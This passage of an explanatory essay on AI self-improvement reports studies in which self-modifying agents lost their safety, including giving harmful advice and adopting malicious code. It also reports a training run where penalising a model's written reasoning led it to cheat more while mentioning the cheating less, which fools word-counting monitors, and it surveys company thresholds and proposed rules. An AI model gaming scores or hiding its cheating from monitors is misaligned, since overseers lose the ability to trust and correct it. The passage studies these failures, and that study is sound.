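| Memory: carried out the harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out the harmful request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result has a simple explanation. The improved workflow made three independent attempts at each task and then picked the best, and Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to favour more detailed answers. If one attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do:

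$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

This is close to the measured 5.6%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true because some requests are more obviously harmful than others. The model itself was no less cautious than before. Choosing the best of several attempts is a standard improvement, which the Darwin Gödel Machine also discovered, and a reviewer who read the code would probably have approved it.

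The memory result is more puzzling, because the notes were about fixing bugs. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience. In the reminder, the agent was told to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself.

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from a single event. One simulated customer-service agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds, so a person inspecting it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

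The researchers also wrote histories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet repeated whatever had earned good ratings before, even when it hurt the user. One told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the histories, the models did nothing unsafe. A misleading history can therefore distort a good model's behaviour, but because people wrote these histories, the test doesn't measure how often agents accumulate misleading ones by themselves.

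Changing the weights had a slower effect. Models trained by Absolute Zero did worse on safety tests after the training, although the programming problems they had set themselves were not openly harmful. In a 200-step run, the decline was gradual. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The models seem more likely to have lost some of their caution through catastrophic forgetting than to have gained a new goal.

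An agent that looks for improvements online can also import faults from other people's code. In one study, researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the 371 resulting samples into tools. The most careful model refused 7.3% of the time, and 69% when the prompt told it to check for safety first.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more robust. Some failures, such as adopting unsafe code, would also occur in an agent that never changed itself. But the failures are hard to dismiss because they appeared in four parts of an agent and none of the repairs fully worked.

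### A penalty that hid the evidence

One defence is to read a model's written reasoning and penalise the model for planning to cheat. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google did this by accident in a small training run, when a penalty meant for shortcuts in the model's work also applied to its written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

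Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In one example, a model cheats 100 times at the start of a run, 11 of them silently, and 126 times at the end, 46 of them silently. Silent cheating has roughly quadrupled, but anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

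Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. The model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty had made it stop mentioning them. The comparison is weaker evidence about why cheating increased, since models often cheat more as training goes on. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

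A self-improving agent could easily make the same mistake by choosing to reject any version whose reasoning mentions a shortcut. The rule sounds sensible, and the score would make it look as if it had worked.

### Can self-improvement reduce cheating?

In some cases, agents already cheat less as they improve. AIDE²'s agents hacked less often as they evolved, and version 96 of the Darwin Gödel Machine made legitimate progress in reducing its model's tendency to invent results. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. Those companies employ many people to find and correct such behaviour, so this shows what a process can do with human guidance.

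The good and bad cases seem to differ mostly in what the score could detect. AIDE² chose agents by their results on hidden data, where many forms of cheating fail. The misevolving agents improved at tasks unrelated to refusing harmful requests, and they got worse at refusing. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the criteria agents use to select their changes, which could well work for faults that a program can test for.

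Somebody has to add a measure of caution. If no person designed the agent's goal, the agent would have to decide for itself that caution was worth measuring, and it would be less likely to do so if it had already become less cautious.

### Who could run such a process?

Almost anyone can let an agent rewrite its harness. ELITE did it for $8, and the agents in PostTrainBench changed a small model's weights for about $30 of computing.

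Training a leading model from scratch costs far more than an ELITE run. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2024 estimated that GPT-4, which is now long out of date, took $78 million of computing to train, nearly ten million times as much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Very few organisations can afford self-improvement on that scale.

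Outsiders therefore depend on models that someone else has trained. A company that rents out a model can watch for misuse and cut users off, but nobody can do this once users have downloaded an open model. A better harness won't turn a weak open model into AGI, for the reasons that limit all such systems, but it could give the model abilities its developer didn't test. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, most of the changes to weights, memory and workflows that reduced agents' safety were made to open models.

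Large laboratories are the most likely source of a runaway process, while smaller groups are more likely to produce capable agents with weak safeguards. The danger from smaller groups grows with each new open model, because anyone with a working self-improvement loop can put the new model into it.

### Company thresholds

The leading companies have said in advance which abilities would make them take more precautions. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

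Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, also from 2025, sets one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and another for AI that could, at a similar cost, replace any Google team that works on improving AI. Google's October report found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress in AI. On 2 November 2026, the company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos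 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Meeting this threshold doesn't mean Claude can improve itself without people, because a company could double its pace even with a person approving every change. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic said in the filing of 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if this became technically possible. Anthropic was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

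Having no plans to do something is weaker than committing not to do it, and here the incentives favor doing it. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Cheng notes that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals had no goal for alignment, the work of making models pursue what people want.

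METR, an outside reviewer, has twice questioned Anthropic's assessment of the risk from its models automating research. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that estimate for the models the company had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. If so, the warning came about four months late, a long delay given METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress has doubled.

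### Proposed rules and their critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. The wait is meant to address the last step towards catastrophe, where changes come faster than people can review them, by giving people time to examine each version before it influences the next. But a fixed wait becomes less effective if each new model contains more that needs checking.

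*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a stronger proposal, the SAFE AI Act. This discussion draft in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and as of early December it had one Republican backer. Rules for the companies with the strongest models would also do little about someone who evolves a downloaded model at home.

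Some critics think the danger is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system with badly distorted goals would fail there first. Their argument works well for the agent that recommends deep breathing for a gunshot wound, because no hospital would keep using it for long. It works less well for faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. A company that uses an agent to fix bugs may never ask it to write malware, and so may never learn that the agent no longer refuses such requests.

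Others think the rules are self-serving. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The danger could be real even if the rules would benefit the person who proposed them, but that benefit is a good reason to look at whom the rules would burden. Large companies can afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so those parts of the plan might well help large companies stay dominant. The waiting period would mainly slow down whoever had the strongest model.
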